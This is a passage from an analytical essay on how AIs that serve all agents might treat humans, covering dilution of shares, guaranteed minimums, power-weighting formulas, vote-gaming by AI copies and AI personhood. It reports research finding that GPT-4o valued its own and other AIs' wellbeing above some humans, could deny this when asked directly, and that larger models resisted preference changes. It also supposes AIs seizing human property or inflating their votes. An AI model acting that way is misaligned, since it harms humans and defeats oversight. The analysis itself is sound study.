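N is the number of lives, a is how strongly the model responds to larger numbers, and b is how much it values one life from the group. Setting the values for two groups equal gives an exchange rate between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a separate comparison, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

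The ratio of ten to one is less precise than it sounds. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the gap in b. With a gap of 0.23, a model whose a is 1 would trade about 1.26 lives for one, while a model whose a is 0.1 would trade about ten for one. So a large exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight preference in a model whose preferences barely depend on how many people are involved.

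A model's answer could also reflect assumptions the researchers didn't intend, such as that help does more good in poorer countries, though that wouldn't explain a gap between America and Japan. The largest models were too consistent for their answers to be just noise. They preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first in under 1 per cent of sampled cases. When they could answer freely, they chose the outcome they had rated highest more than 60 per cent of the time. But picking a letter in an imaginary case is very different from deciding who gets a hospital bed, and newer models may give other answers.

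These results challenge the expectation that an AI will treat us as we treat others. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models come to share values because they learn from much of the same text. But hardly anyone sets out to teach that an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese one, and an American company built GPT-4o. Whatever the model absorbed from human writing, it didn't simply copy how people behave. If we set a good example, an AI might learn an equally distorted version of it.

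### Instructions

Developers can shape an AI's values deliberately instead of leaving them to whatever it picks up from text. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they list several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic uses the document in training and says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but also that Claude might not always live up to it.

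Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines a broad aim with a narrow prohibition. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, honest and "caring about the world", which could include many beings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the document also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity. A model that misjudged who belonged to "the world" would still have a plain rule about humans. This resembles the combined rule of serving all humans and any other agents.

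### Sharing a law with robots

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson says he asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. At a workshop shortly afterwards, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that the important thing was to give robots the right values.

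Hanson thinks both groups overlook the importance of law. A person choosing a country to retire to would want low prices, some people she liked, and laws that kept the locals from robbing her. She wouldn't look for a country full of sickly, stupid people, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. He thinks humans will be in a similar position once robots are vastly more capable, because humans will have few skills to sell and will need robots to respect their property. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, he expects humans to live comfortably on their savings, though without a central role in society.

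This is how Paine's warning could apply to an AI. Suppose 98 AIs own one unit of property each and humans own two units between them. If the AIs seized the humans' property and divided it equally, each would gain about 0.02 units. But the seizure would show that owners can lose what they have when enough others want it. If that raised an AI's own chance of losing everything by more than about 2 percentage points, it would be worse off on average. This risk protects humans less when they own more. If they owned 98 units, each AI would double its property by joining in, and its risk would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points to outweigh the gain.

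The students' answer would set a different precedent. A law that strips someone of his privileges because he has become a robot makes rights depend on what kind of being he is. If robots later controlled that law, they would only need to change which kind of being loses its rights.

Even fair human laws might contain precedents that humans would regret. They treat cows as property, and Hanson remarks that people don't really like wild animals much, because these animals don't obey the law and are poor trading partners. If AIs inherited all of human law, they would inherit the idea that some beings can own things and others can only be owned. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* proposes that AIs learn human values from law, but that only democratic human governments should set new precedents. As long as AIs accepted this restriction, they could not reclassify humans as property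 on their own authority.

One commenter on Hanson's post doubted that law alone would restrain powerful robots. The commenter thought markets have been fair only where something stopped the people at the top from cheating, so the law would have to prevent any one robot or group from gaining control. That might be possible with many competing AIs, but if a single AI dominated, nobody would be left to apply the precedent to it. Another commenter asked why engineers who can make robots value obeying the law wouldn't give them other values as well.

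### Reasons an AI might accept

An AI might also follow a precedent because it agrees with the reasoning behind it. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe Anthropic's constitution as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself and meant to instil values in Claude by discussing the reasons for them. An AI that understands a reason can apply it to cases its teachers never considered, which is useful if the reason is good but dangerous if it isn't. Asimov's robots, for example, learned to judge people by their minds and then used that standard to raise their own status.

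Good's rule could appeal to an AI that expected a more capable successor. Suppose the AI could gain 1 unit by mistreating humans, and would lose 20 if a superior treated it the same way. It would do better to treat humans well if this raised its chance of escaping such treatment by more than 5 percentage points. But the superior would have to know how the AI had behaved and care about it. If everyone knew which AI would be the most powerful ever, that AI would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. The one just below it could then expect no reward for following the rule, and the same reasoning would apply at each level down to us. The case for the rule is stronger if no AI can be sure that it is the most powerful there will ever be, much as a chooser behind the veil of ignorance can't be sure of her position.

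Some of Paine's reasons could also be turned against us. He argued that people who deny others their rights forfeit their own. He thought the only just reason to take away someone's vote was to punish him, for a limited time, for trying to take it from others. An AI that accepted this argument and looked at how humans had treated animals, or earlier AIs, might conclude that humans had forfeited their claims. Its sense of justice would then make it more dangerous to us than an indifferent AI. Paine's rule about enemies offers some protection, since an AI that followed it would have to guard humans from oppression even if it thought they had behaved badly.

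### Confining a precedent

A judge who doesn't want to follow an earlier decision can often find some difference between the two cases. An AI could do the same with a precedent set by humans, or with one of its own. The 98 AIs could take the humans' two units of property and then agree that only biological creatures may lose their property this way. If they all believed this, none would be at greater risk than before, and each would keep its gain.

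Paine's warning that a precedent "will" reach the person who sets it is too strong, and his own essay contains an exclusion that didn't spread to the people who made it. To explain what he means by a generation, he imagines a France of 24 million people, half of them male, and gives the authority to govern to the six million men over 21. He gives no reason for leaving out women. French men gained a general right to vote in 1848 and French women in 1944, and in those 96 years, denying women the vote didn't cause men to lose theirs.

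The argument about precedent fits the Terror better than it fits AIs seizing human property, because the victims and their accusers were so alike that one revolutionary could easily imagine himself in the place of another. But AIs will also differ from each other in age, ability and maker. The weakest of them might take the seizure to mean that any weak agent can lose its property, not just a biological one, and fear for its own. Nobody knows whether AIs would draw that lesson or decide that the precedent applies only to biological agents, and they would have an obvious interest in the second conclusion because it would let them keep the property.

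### When nobody can enforce it

Paine addressed people who might lose power. He thought the law existed partly to make up for differences in strength, since in a state of nature "the weak cannot protect themselves against the strong". An AI that no rival or law could constrain would have nothing to fear from a bad precedent. It would uphold Hanson's shared law only as long as doing so was convenient.

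This defeats Paine's argument as a threat to the AI, but precedents might still matter earlier, while humans are choosing what to teach it. An AI that had learned to care about weaker beings wouldn't need a threat to treat them well. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that early lessons could last. When they described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, larger models were less willing to accept big reversals. They caution that this doesn't show present models actively resisting change. If later models did resist, bad lessons would be as hard to remove as good ones.

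### Teaching an AI to favour humans

A designer could ignore all of this and train an AI to put humans first. *Speciesism in AI* suggests that models already do so in many cases, without any improvement in how people treat animals. Further training can change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues used census data and a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the assembly's choices. On test questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

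The model still disagreed in nearly one answer in ten, and the test covered stated preferences, not decisions with consequences. GPT-4o still valued its own wellbeing above that of some people, even though OpenAI had trained it before its release. Training can make a model deny a preference that shows up again when someone asks about it indirectly. Existing tests can't show how well a human-first rule would hold in an AI that was more capable than humans and had something to gain by dropping it.

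If the training worked, humans would be safe whatever precedents they had set. Precedent matters more if the training partly fails and the AI falls back on patterns it learned from human behaviour. A record of strong beings caring for weak ones that can suffer and can't retaliate would then help humans. People could add to that record by treating animals and helpless humans better, without building an AI that serves companies, bee colonies or every other agent.

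## Dilution, guaranteed minimums and proportional shares

An AI could learn to care about every kind of being and still leave humans with very little, because it would have to divide its help among so many others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, faced this objection in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever wanted companies to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. In his view, people model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, which gives rise to their empathy for animals. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

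Patel replied that most sentient beings would then be AIs. He expected there to be "trillions, eventually quadrillions" of them, and humans to be a very small fraction. He doubted that care for all sentient life was the best criterion if the goal was some kind of human control over the future. Sutskever conceded that it might not be, but he still thought companies should consider the idea. He suggested that capping the power of the most powerful AI would also help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

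Sutskever's argument is about which AI would be easier to build, so it isn't a reply to Patel's. An AI that felt for every sentient being would still have to choose among them whenever it couldn't help them all. Sutskever seemed aware of such limits, and warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful AI pursued care for sentient life single-mindedly. He claimed only that things could go well "at least for quite some time" if the first few such systems cared for sentient life.

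### How far a share can shrink

Suppose 8 billion humans share the world with 8 trillion digital agents, and an AI gives every member of its circle an equal share of its help. Together, humans would then receive about 0.1 per cent of that help. With 8 quadrillion digital agents, they would receive about a millionth. Dilution is the fall in each member's share as the circle grows. It can happen without anyone expelling a human or reinterpreting a rule, so even a perfectly stable recognition rule doesn't prevent it.

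The harm from dilution depends on what the AI is dividing. A group with 0.1 per cent of the votes has almost no control, however large the electorate. With energy, the size of the total matters too, since a thousandth of a supply that has grown ten-thousandfold is ten times the original supply. Knowledge needn't shrink, because trillions of agents can use the same weather forecast without leaving less for anyone. An AI that empowered all agents would distribute all three, so humans might lose their influence well before they lost their comfort. Patel was worried about control, where dilution is most harmful.

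Nobody knows whether such populations will exist. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), digital minds are still largely hypothetical. Today's AI systems have interests that matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts, who put the chance of digital minds at 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. A rule to serve all agents could face dilution sooner than Sutskever's rule, because a program might pass a test of agency even if nobody has shown that it feels anything.

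### Minds that need less

Digital minds might also have stronger claims than their numbers alone would give them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had imagined such beings as an objection to utilitarianism, which would apparently require sacrificing everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could actually build them in several ways.

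Computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It might also feel more pleasure. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make a digital mind's pleasure as intense as pain. And if well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

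*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the possibility that a single digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human with the possibility that a great many digital minds, none of them special, might together outweigh humanity. The distinction matters for designing a remedy, because a limit on how much any one member can claim would stop a single mind from taking everything but would not restrict the total of a trillion modest claims.

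Treating everyone alike can starve humans when digital minds are far more numerous and need far less. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would need 1/120 as much as a human. Suppose a government collects ten times what 8 billion humans need to survive, and divides it equally among those humans and 8 trillion digital minds. Each gets about 1 per cent of what a human needs, which is about 1.2 times what a digital mind needs, so the digital minds survive and the humans starve.

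The government could instead spend each unit of money where it does the most good. Humans would fare no better, since the money that supports a human for one day would support a digital mind for 120 days. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding such results seems to require favouring humans over digital minds with claims at least as strong, restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. They are uneasy about favouring humans, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals.

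### A reserved share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise in which humanity gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and keeps 0.01 per cent. Someone who cared only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving them everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

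That second estimate depends on enormous growth. If total resources grew a million times, 0.01 per cent of them would be 100 times everything that humans have now. If they grew a thousand times, it would be only a tenth. Humans would break even if resources grew ten thousand times, and would need more growth than that if their own population rose.

At first, the compromise would also give humans less than equal shares would. Among 8 trillion digital minds, equal shares would leave humans with 0.1 per cent, ten times the 0.01 per cent reserved for them under the compromise. Because the reserved share is fixed, it becomes better for humans once there are more than about 80 trillion digital minds. But this protection would come from reserving a share specifically for humans, rather than from widening the group the AI serves.

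### Equal shares, weighted shares and a floor

A designer who wanted to avoid naming any group could apply a general formula to every member. The simplest is equal shares. Under proportional shares, each member's portion depends on its weight relative to everyone else's, and the weight could be capability. A third option is to guarantee each member a minimum, however many members there are, and divide the rest in some other way.

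Suppose a society has 1,000 units of resources a year and ten human members, each with a capability of 10. It then admits AIs with a capability of 1,000, who use resources but add none. The table shows what each human receives. In the last column, every member first gets a floor of 6 units, and the society divides the rest in proportion to capability.

| AIs admitted | Equal shares | Shares weighted by capability | Floor of 6, remainder weighted by capability |
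|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 | 6.04 |
| 156 | 6.02 | 0.06 | 6.00 |
| 990 | 1 | 0.01 | Unaffordable, since it would cost 6,000 |

Weighting by capability shrinks humans' shares fastest, and it does so when humans are weak, which is when belonging to a wide circle was supposed to benefit them. Ninety AIs are enough to reduce each human's share from 100 units to about 0.11. A cap like the one Sutskever suggested would help a great deal. If no one's weight could exceed 20, each human would receive 5.26 units among 90 AIs. But among 990 AIs, each human would receive only half a unit, because the cap limits each AI's weight but not the number of AIs.

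A designer might instead weight members by bargaining power, so that each got what it could have secured in a negotiation. Shulman and Bostrom note that super-beneficiaries would then gain no more than their bargaining power allowed, whatever they might do with the resources. This would suit humans while they held most of the power. But Shulman and Bostrom think it comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right, and it gives no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable. Once AIs were far stronger, humans would again be like Gauthier's outsiders, with little to offer.

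In every row where there is enough to provide the floor, humans do better under equal shares than under the floor, except for a tie before any AIs arrive. The floor's advantage is that it sets in advance a minimum that nobody may fall below. Equal shares shrink gradually past the amount a human needs, and the rule doesn't mark when that happens.

### When there isn't enough for the floor

Guaranteeing each of N members a minimum of f units takes N × f units, so a society with R units in total can keep the guarantee only while N × f is no more than R. With 1,000 units and a minimum of 6, it can support at most 166 members. When a 167th applies, the society has to lower the minimum, refuse the applicant or remove an existing member.

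Each of these choices brings back the motive to exclude some agents. In the reservoir example, the committee gained nothing by cutting off the widow in a wet year. Members of a society well below its limit similarly don't gain much by excluding a newcomer if they care mainly about their guaranteed minimum, because the newcomer only reduces their surplus. At the limit, each admission threatens someone's minimum, and members who had interpreted "agent" loosely would start to interpret it strictly. The guarantee is therefore most vulnerable to self-serving redefinition when members most need it.

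Lowering the floor would be much harder on humans than on digital minds. If humans need 5 units to survive and digital minds need 1/120 of that, a floor of 1 is less than humans need to survive but 24 times what digital minds need. The society could set the floor by need instead. In the earlier example, the government had enough to support 80 billion humans. Supporting 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds would take as much as supporting about 75 billion humans, so everyone could live. This looks far more promising than an equal stipend, but another 8 per cent or so of digital minds would use up the budget.

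Under a guaranteed minimum, humans would also take the most resources to support. Excluding one human would free enough to support 120 digital minds, so a majority that wanted to save resources would have a reason to exclude humans. That reason might exist even without selfish motives, since an AI trying to keep as many agents as possible above their minimums would make the same saving by excluding humans.

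The limit on numbers rises if newcomers produce something. Suppose each AI in the table contributed 4 units a year. Each arrival would then use a net 2 units of the society's resources instead of 6, and the society could admit 470 AIs instead of 156. If each AI contributed at least 6 units, the society could admit any number without pushing anyone below the guaranteed minimum. But Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which digital minds keep multiplying until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Those minds would have nothing to pay into a common fund, and humans who had to compete with them for work couldn't live on the same wages.

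Shulman and Bostrom propose regulating the creation of digital minds. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit how fast people could do this, because otherwise a few prolific parents would bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or apply for one of a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for these humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

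A bond seems better than a quota for keeping many kinds of agents included. It excludes nobody for the kind of being they are, and it ensures that each newcomer arrives with enough to pay for its own guaranteed minimum. Existing members then have no reason to question whether the newcomer is really an agent. But the bond would have to cover that minimum for as long as the newcomer exists, and a digital mind might run for thousands of years.

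None of this works for votes, because the resources behind a guaranteed minimum can grow, but humans' share of the electorate can grow only if others' share shrinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that giving each AI instance one vote would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. Without such a limit, digital minds could vote to abolish the guaranteed minimum. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that keeping a good arrangement stable is harder than describing one.

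They consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to pass that wish on to their successors. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent, and tentatively suggest that it may be less troubling than doing the same to children. A programmer has to give a machine some preferences, and might be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict. Humans would then depend mostly on the minds' values for protection, and designers would face the familiar problem of getting those values right.

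### Favouring whoever has least

Under a guaranteed minimum, everyone below a set line counts as urgent and everyone above it as secure. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more gradual alternative, in which an increase in power counts for more the less power its recipient has. They designed it for an AI that serves humans, and it doesn't require information about people's actual goals.

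They start with each person's individual power, I, measured in bits. For every goal she might have, they estimate the probability that she would attain it, with a discount for delay. They raise each probability to a power greater than one, suggesting squaring as the natural choice, then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of four goals she picks has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as on Klyubin and colleagues' measure.

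The two measures differ when chance determines the outcome. In the hall with four doors, if a machine moves a person to a random room, she has zero bits on Klyubin and colleagues' measure. On Heitzig and Potham's, if her possible goals are to reach each of the four rooms, each goal has a probability of 1/4. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1/4, so her power is –2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer reliable options, so an AI using their measure would rather give someone a choice between two certain outcomes than among four that each happen only half the time if chosen.

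To combine people into a single score for aggregate power, P, they use this formula:

P = –log₂ Σ 2^(–ξI)

The sum runs over all humans, and ξ sets how strongly the AI favours those with the least power. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 10 bits adds about a thousandth. A smaller sum means a higher score. Nobody's contribution can fall below zero, so once a person is very powerful, giving her more power hardly changes the score.

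Suppose an AI has 4 bits of power to divide between two people who start with none, and ξ = 1. If each gets 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and P is 1. If one gets 3 bits and the other gets 1, P falls to about 0.68. If one gets all 4, P is slightly below zero. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to split resources equally in most cases, except when returns increase so steeply that giving a large amount to one person yields far more power than splitting it between two.

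Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. For example, the score must depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. Making everyone wait longer for their goals also mustn't change which of two situations scores higher. The conditions leave three families of formula. In the first, extra bits count for more the more bits a person already has, and in the second they always count the same. Heitzig and Potham rule out both by requiring either that a transfer from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, or that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

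### One person's last choice

The formula especially protects a person's last bit of power, the difference between having two options and having one. Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit, and the AI could take one person's bit to give the other k as much power as it liked.

Before the change, each person adds 2^(–ξ) to the sum, so the total is (k + 1) × 2^(–ξ). Afterwards, the person with no bits adds 2⁰ = 1, and the others each add a positive amount, however small, so the new sum is always more than 1. The change must therefore make the score worse if the old sum was at most 1, which is true whenever k is at most 2^ξ – 1.

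With ξ = 3, this gives k = 7. With seven others, the old sum is 8 × 1/8 = 1, and no gain to them can make up for the one person's loss. With eight others, the old sum is 1.125, and the guarantee fails. The AI could then improve the score by taking away one person's last choice, as long as it raised the other eight above 2 bits each. One additional person is therefore enough to break the guarantee, and the gain required is fairly modest.

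It also assumes that the others start with 1 bit each. If a second person has none, the AI can take the first person's last bit and still raise the score by giving the second person 2 bits. That may be the right choice, since the second person would otherwise have had no options, but it leaves the first person with none.

Protecting each person against the combined gains of 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended a ξ of at least 1 and gave 1 as an example. At that value, the guarantee protects a person against the gains of only one other person. With a ξ of 33, the AI would choose much as Rawls's chooser does, even when a tiny gain for the worst-off means a large loss for everyone else.

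### Extending the measure to all agents

Heitzig and Potham apply their formula only to humans. The extension to all agents below is not theirs, but it is a natural way to test whether an AI that serves every agent would protect humans under a rule that favours the weak.

With ξ = 1, each additional bit of power halves a member's contribution to the sum. A small increase in power therefore counts 16 times as much for an agent with 1 bit as for an agent with 5 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. This favours humans if they have 1 bit and AIs have 5, but works against them by the same factor if the numbers are reversed. A thermostat that can switch a heater on or off might have about 1 bit, so if it counted as an agent, the AI would give more weight to empowering it than to empowering a person with 32 goals within reach (5 bits).

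The number of agents also matters. The table again assumes 8 billion humans, 8 trillion digital agents and ξ = 1. The last column shows humans' share of the total weight. If everyone gained slightly more power, this is the share of the benefit, as the AI values it, that would come from humans.

| Power of each human | Power of each digital agent | Humans' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
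| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.006% |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.1% |
| 1 bit | 5 bits | 1.6% |
| 1 bit | 20 bits | 99.8% |

The last row best supports the argument that wide circles protect humans. If trillions of digital agents became vastly more powerful and humans were left with almost no choices, an AI following the extended formula would devote nearly all its concern to humans, even without a clause that mentioned them. An AI that weighted members by capability would do the opposite. A digital super-beneficiary couldn't claim everything either, because its gains can improve the score only up to a limit.

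But the result depends on all the digital agents being powerful. If even 1 per cent of them had only 1 bit, those 80 billion weak agents would outweigh the 8 billion humans by ten to one. A realistic population would probably include many simple programs, and the AI would spend most of its effort on them. The formula works well with a few very demanding members but badly with a great many weak ones, the distinction Shulman and Bostrom's critic drew.

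Differences in resource requirements could also cancel much of the advantage. Suppose raising a human's power by one bit takes 120 times as many resources as raising a digital agent's, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's example about energy. The AI would then prefer to help digital agents until each was about 7 bits ahead, able to attain about 120 times as many goals as a human, before it turned to the humans. With ξ = 3, it would switch at a lead of about 2.3 bits, or about five times as many goals.

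### A reason to leave out the weakest

Heitzig and Potham warn that in very large settings their approach is likely to run into problems with population ethics (how to compare groups of different sizes) and with identifying who counts as human. These problems could be serious because every member adds something to the formula's sum, so each additional member lowers the score, however happy or powerful that member is.

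In the earlier example of three people with 5, 5 and 1 bits, an AI trying to raise their average had an incentive to stop counting the weakest. With ξ = 1, their score is 0.83. It rises to 1.68 if the AI works hard and brings the weakest person up to 2 bits, but to 4 if the AI stops counting her. The weakest member contributes most to the sum, which makes the AI attend to her but also gives it the greatest incentive to exclude her.

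Heitzig and Potham treat the list of humans as given, so this isn't a flaw in how they use the formula. It would become one if the AI could influence who was on the list, by preventing births or by judging who qualifies. Extending the formula to all agents makes this much more likely, because "agent" is less clearly defined than "human".

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their conditions may seem extreme, especially the strong aversion to inequality, though they think minimal individual rights can justify it. They also acknowledge that an AI might acquire more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. If its makers trained its model of the world badly, it might adopt the convenient but false belief that people have more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham have tested the approach only on simple theoretical cases,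 and they ask for independent attempts to find faults in it.

### Which scheme would protect humans

Weighting by capability gives humans less as AIs get stronger, so it can be set aside. Equal shares protect humans' standing but fail once there are enough other members, unless resources grow at least as fast as the membership. Heitzig and Potham's formula suits a world of a few powerful AIs and many weak humans better than one that also contains trillions of simple agents.

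A guaranteed minimum comes closest to keeping the promise, provided that it is enough for a human to live on and that whoever creates a new member has to supply that member's minimum. Under those conditions, 8 trillion new members would take nothing from what humans need. The group could be as wide as anyone liked, since its members would have no reason to keep newcomers out. Humans might have very little influence, which wouldn't satisfy Patel, but they would be alive and secure.

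A floor could be combined with some of Heitzig and Potham's ideas. They mention that an AI could serve its own users as long as it never took an action that it expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. This would be a floor for humanity as a whole, although one person could still lose power while others gained it. The rule would also explicitly specify humans, as would most of the arrangements that reliably protect them.

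Serving more agents might increase support for a guaranteed minimum. An AI that expected to fall behind newer models would have a selfish reason to support a minimum for the weak, but it would need only enough to keep itself running. If that takes 1/120 of what a human needs, the AI could vote to cut a minimum set at human needs by more than 99 per cent and still be safe.

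## Creating, faking and exploiting membership

An AI with a vote could vote to cut a guaranteed minimum, and under a rule that counts every agent, the easiest way to gain votes may be to make more agents. People could also build machines that merely look like members, or use a member's standing to threaten everyone else. None of this requires expelling humans, so the rule could stay in force while humans got very little from it.

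### Making more members

Suppose a town of 20,000 adults votes on whether to sell its water to a data centre, and every agent has one vote. All the townspeople vote no. The company that owns the data centre then starts 30,000 copies of a program that can plan and pursue goals. The copies all vote yes, and the sale is approved by 30,000 votes to 20,000. If an AI divided its help equally among these 50,000 agents, the company's copies would get 60 per cent of it.

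A single company can already run that many agents. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. These agents don't vote on anything, but Mint adds that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. An owner with that much control could probably make its agents vote as it wished.

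Computer networks have a similar problem. Someone might store copies of a file with five strangers in case one of them is dishonest. If all five are the same person using different names, that person can destroy every copy. John Douceur calls this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He proves that it is always possible unless a trusted authority vouches for identities or the network meets conditions he considers unrealistic.

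A network without such an authority could make newcomers prove that they are separate by giving them work that one computer couldn't do alone. Suppose each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. Someone with 30,000 times a laptop's computing power can gain 30,000 identities in that minute. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, someone with a single laptop can also gain many identities by solving one puzzle a minute, each under a new name.

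Members could vouch for newcomers instead. But if any three members can admit someone, three dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. If 20,000 honest members don't coordinate their checks, even one dishonest laptop could present a different identity to each group of three and end up with 6,666 identities.

Douceur concludes that these tests work only if everyone has nearly the same resources and checks all identities at the same time, and if the number of vouchers required is larger than the number of cheats. Resources would be even less equal in a society of humans and powerful AIs than in the networks he considered, so puzzles would in effect give votes to whoever owned the most computers.

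The company in the town may not be cheating. In a Sybil attack, one computer poses as many, but the company's copies might really be 30,000 agents, each with its own memory and task. An honest authority that gave every agent exactly one identity would then have to register them all. Whether they are one agent or 30,000 is the same kind of question as whether a bee colony is one agent or many, and learning more about their minds might not answer it. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* points out that even if we knew definitively which AIs matter morally, we would still have to decide how to allocate votes to copies.

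### Looking like a member

An owner could also build a machine that persuades people to treat it as a member. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which would show every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He lists its ingredients as fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims about its own experiences, a sense of self, apparent desires, planning and autonomy. He thought developers could combine these within two or three years, mostly with existing technology. He also thought anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could do much of the work by writing instructions in plain English.

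Suleyman sees no evidence that present AI systems are conscious. He worries that people will campaign for AI rights anyway, and that nobody will be able to prove them wrong, because consciousness can't be observed from outside and researchers have proposed at least 22 theories of it. An AI that remembers what it has said about its preferences could give a consistent account of a life, and then claim to suffer when someone goes against those preferences.

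This kind of fakery threatens a rule to serve all sentient beings more than a rule to serve all agents, because a machine can describe pain without feeling any. A machine that sets goals, makes plans and carries them out without asking permission would pass most tests of agency, and it's hard to say what more it would need to be a real agent. A builder can therefore add to the number of agents without deceiving anyone, which may not be possible with sentient beings.

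Suleyman wants companies to design AIs that don't claim to have feelings and that occasionally remind users they are talking to an AI. He says that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it, not by accident, but that may be too confident. Presumably nobody designed GPT-3, an early language model, to express a sense of honour. Yet when philosophers gave it their essays about it, it replied that it was not conscious and felt no pain, and then that it was answering only "to defend my honor".

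His remedy would also destroy evidence, because if every company trained its AIs to deny having feelings, a conscious AI would deny them too. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) mentions a different policy he proposed with Mara Garza, that designers should make AIs provoke feelings in users that fit the AI's actual moral status. This is fairer to a conscious AI, but designers can follow it only once they know that status.

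### When nobody can tell

Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build AIs that might have experiences as rich as ours, or none at all, well before anyone settles on a theory of consciousness. People therefore often won't know whether an AI is a person. If they refuse these AIs full rights and the AIs turn out to be persons, owning them is slavery and deleting them is killing. If they grant full rights and the AIs turn out to be mere machines, they will have made real sacrifices for things whose interests didn't justify them.

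Suppose an AI that costs $10 a month to run has a 15 per cent chance of being a person, and someone deletes it and spends the money on a Disney subscription. Schwitzgebel compares this to rolling a die to watch some films, knowing that somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. But granting the AI full rights is dangerous too. Researchers might need to switch it off, or might want to test its safety by putting it in an artificial world that it believes is real, which he thinks would be an unethical deception if done to a person.

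This dilemma is a problem for anyone who hoped to protect vulnerable beings with a presumption of inclusion, which resolves every doubt in favour of membership. A company that wanted more members could get them by keeping people unsure whether its machines were conscious, without having to convince anyone that they were.

In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers giving such an AI, whom he calls Billy, 15 per cent of a person's rights. A rescue worker choosing between one human and a group of Billies would save the Billies only if there were at least seven. Billy would have 15 per cent of a vote. In the town, the company's 30,000 copies would have 4,500 votes, but the company could win back its majority by running about 134,000 copies. Partial rights can also fail to protect Billy. If the usual fine for stealing $100 is $300, a thief who steals $100 from Billy is fined $45 and still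 gains $55.

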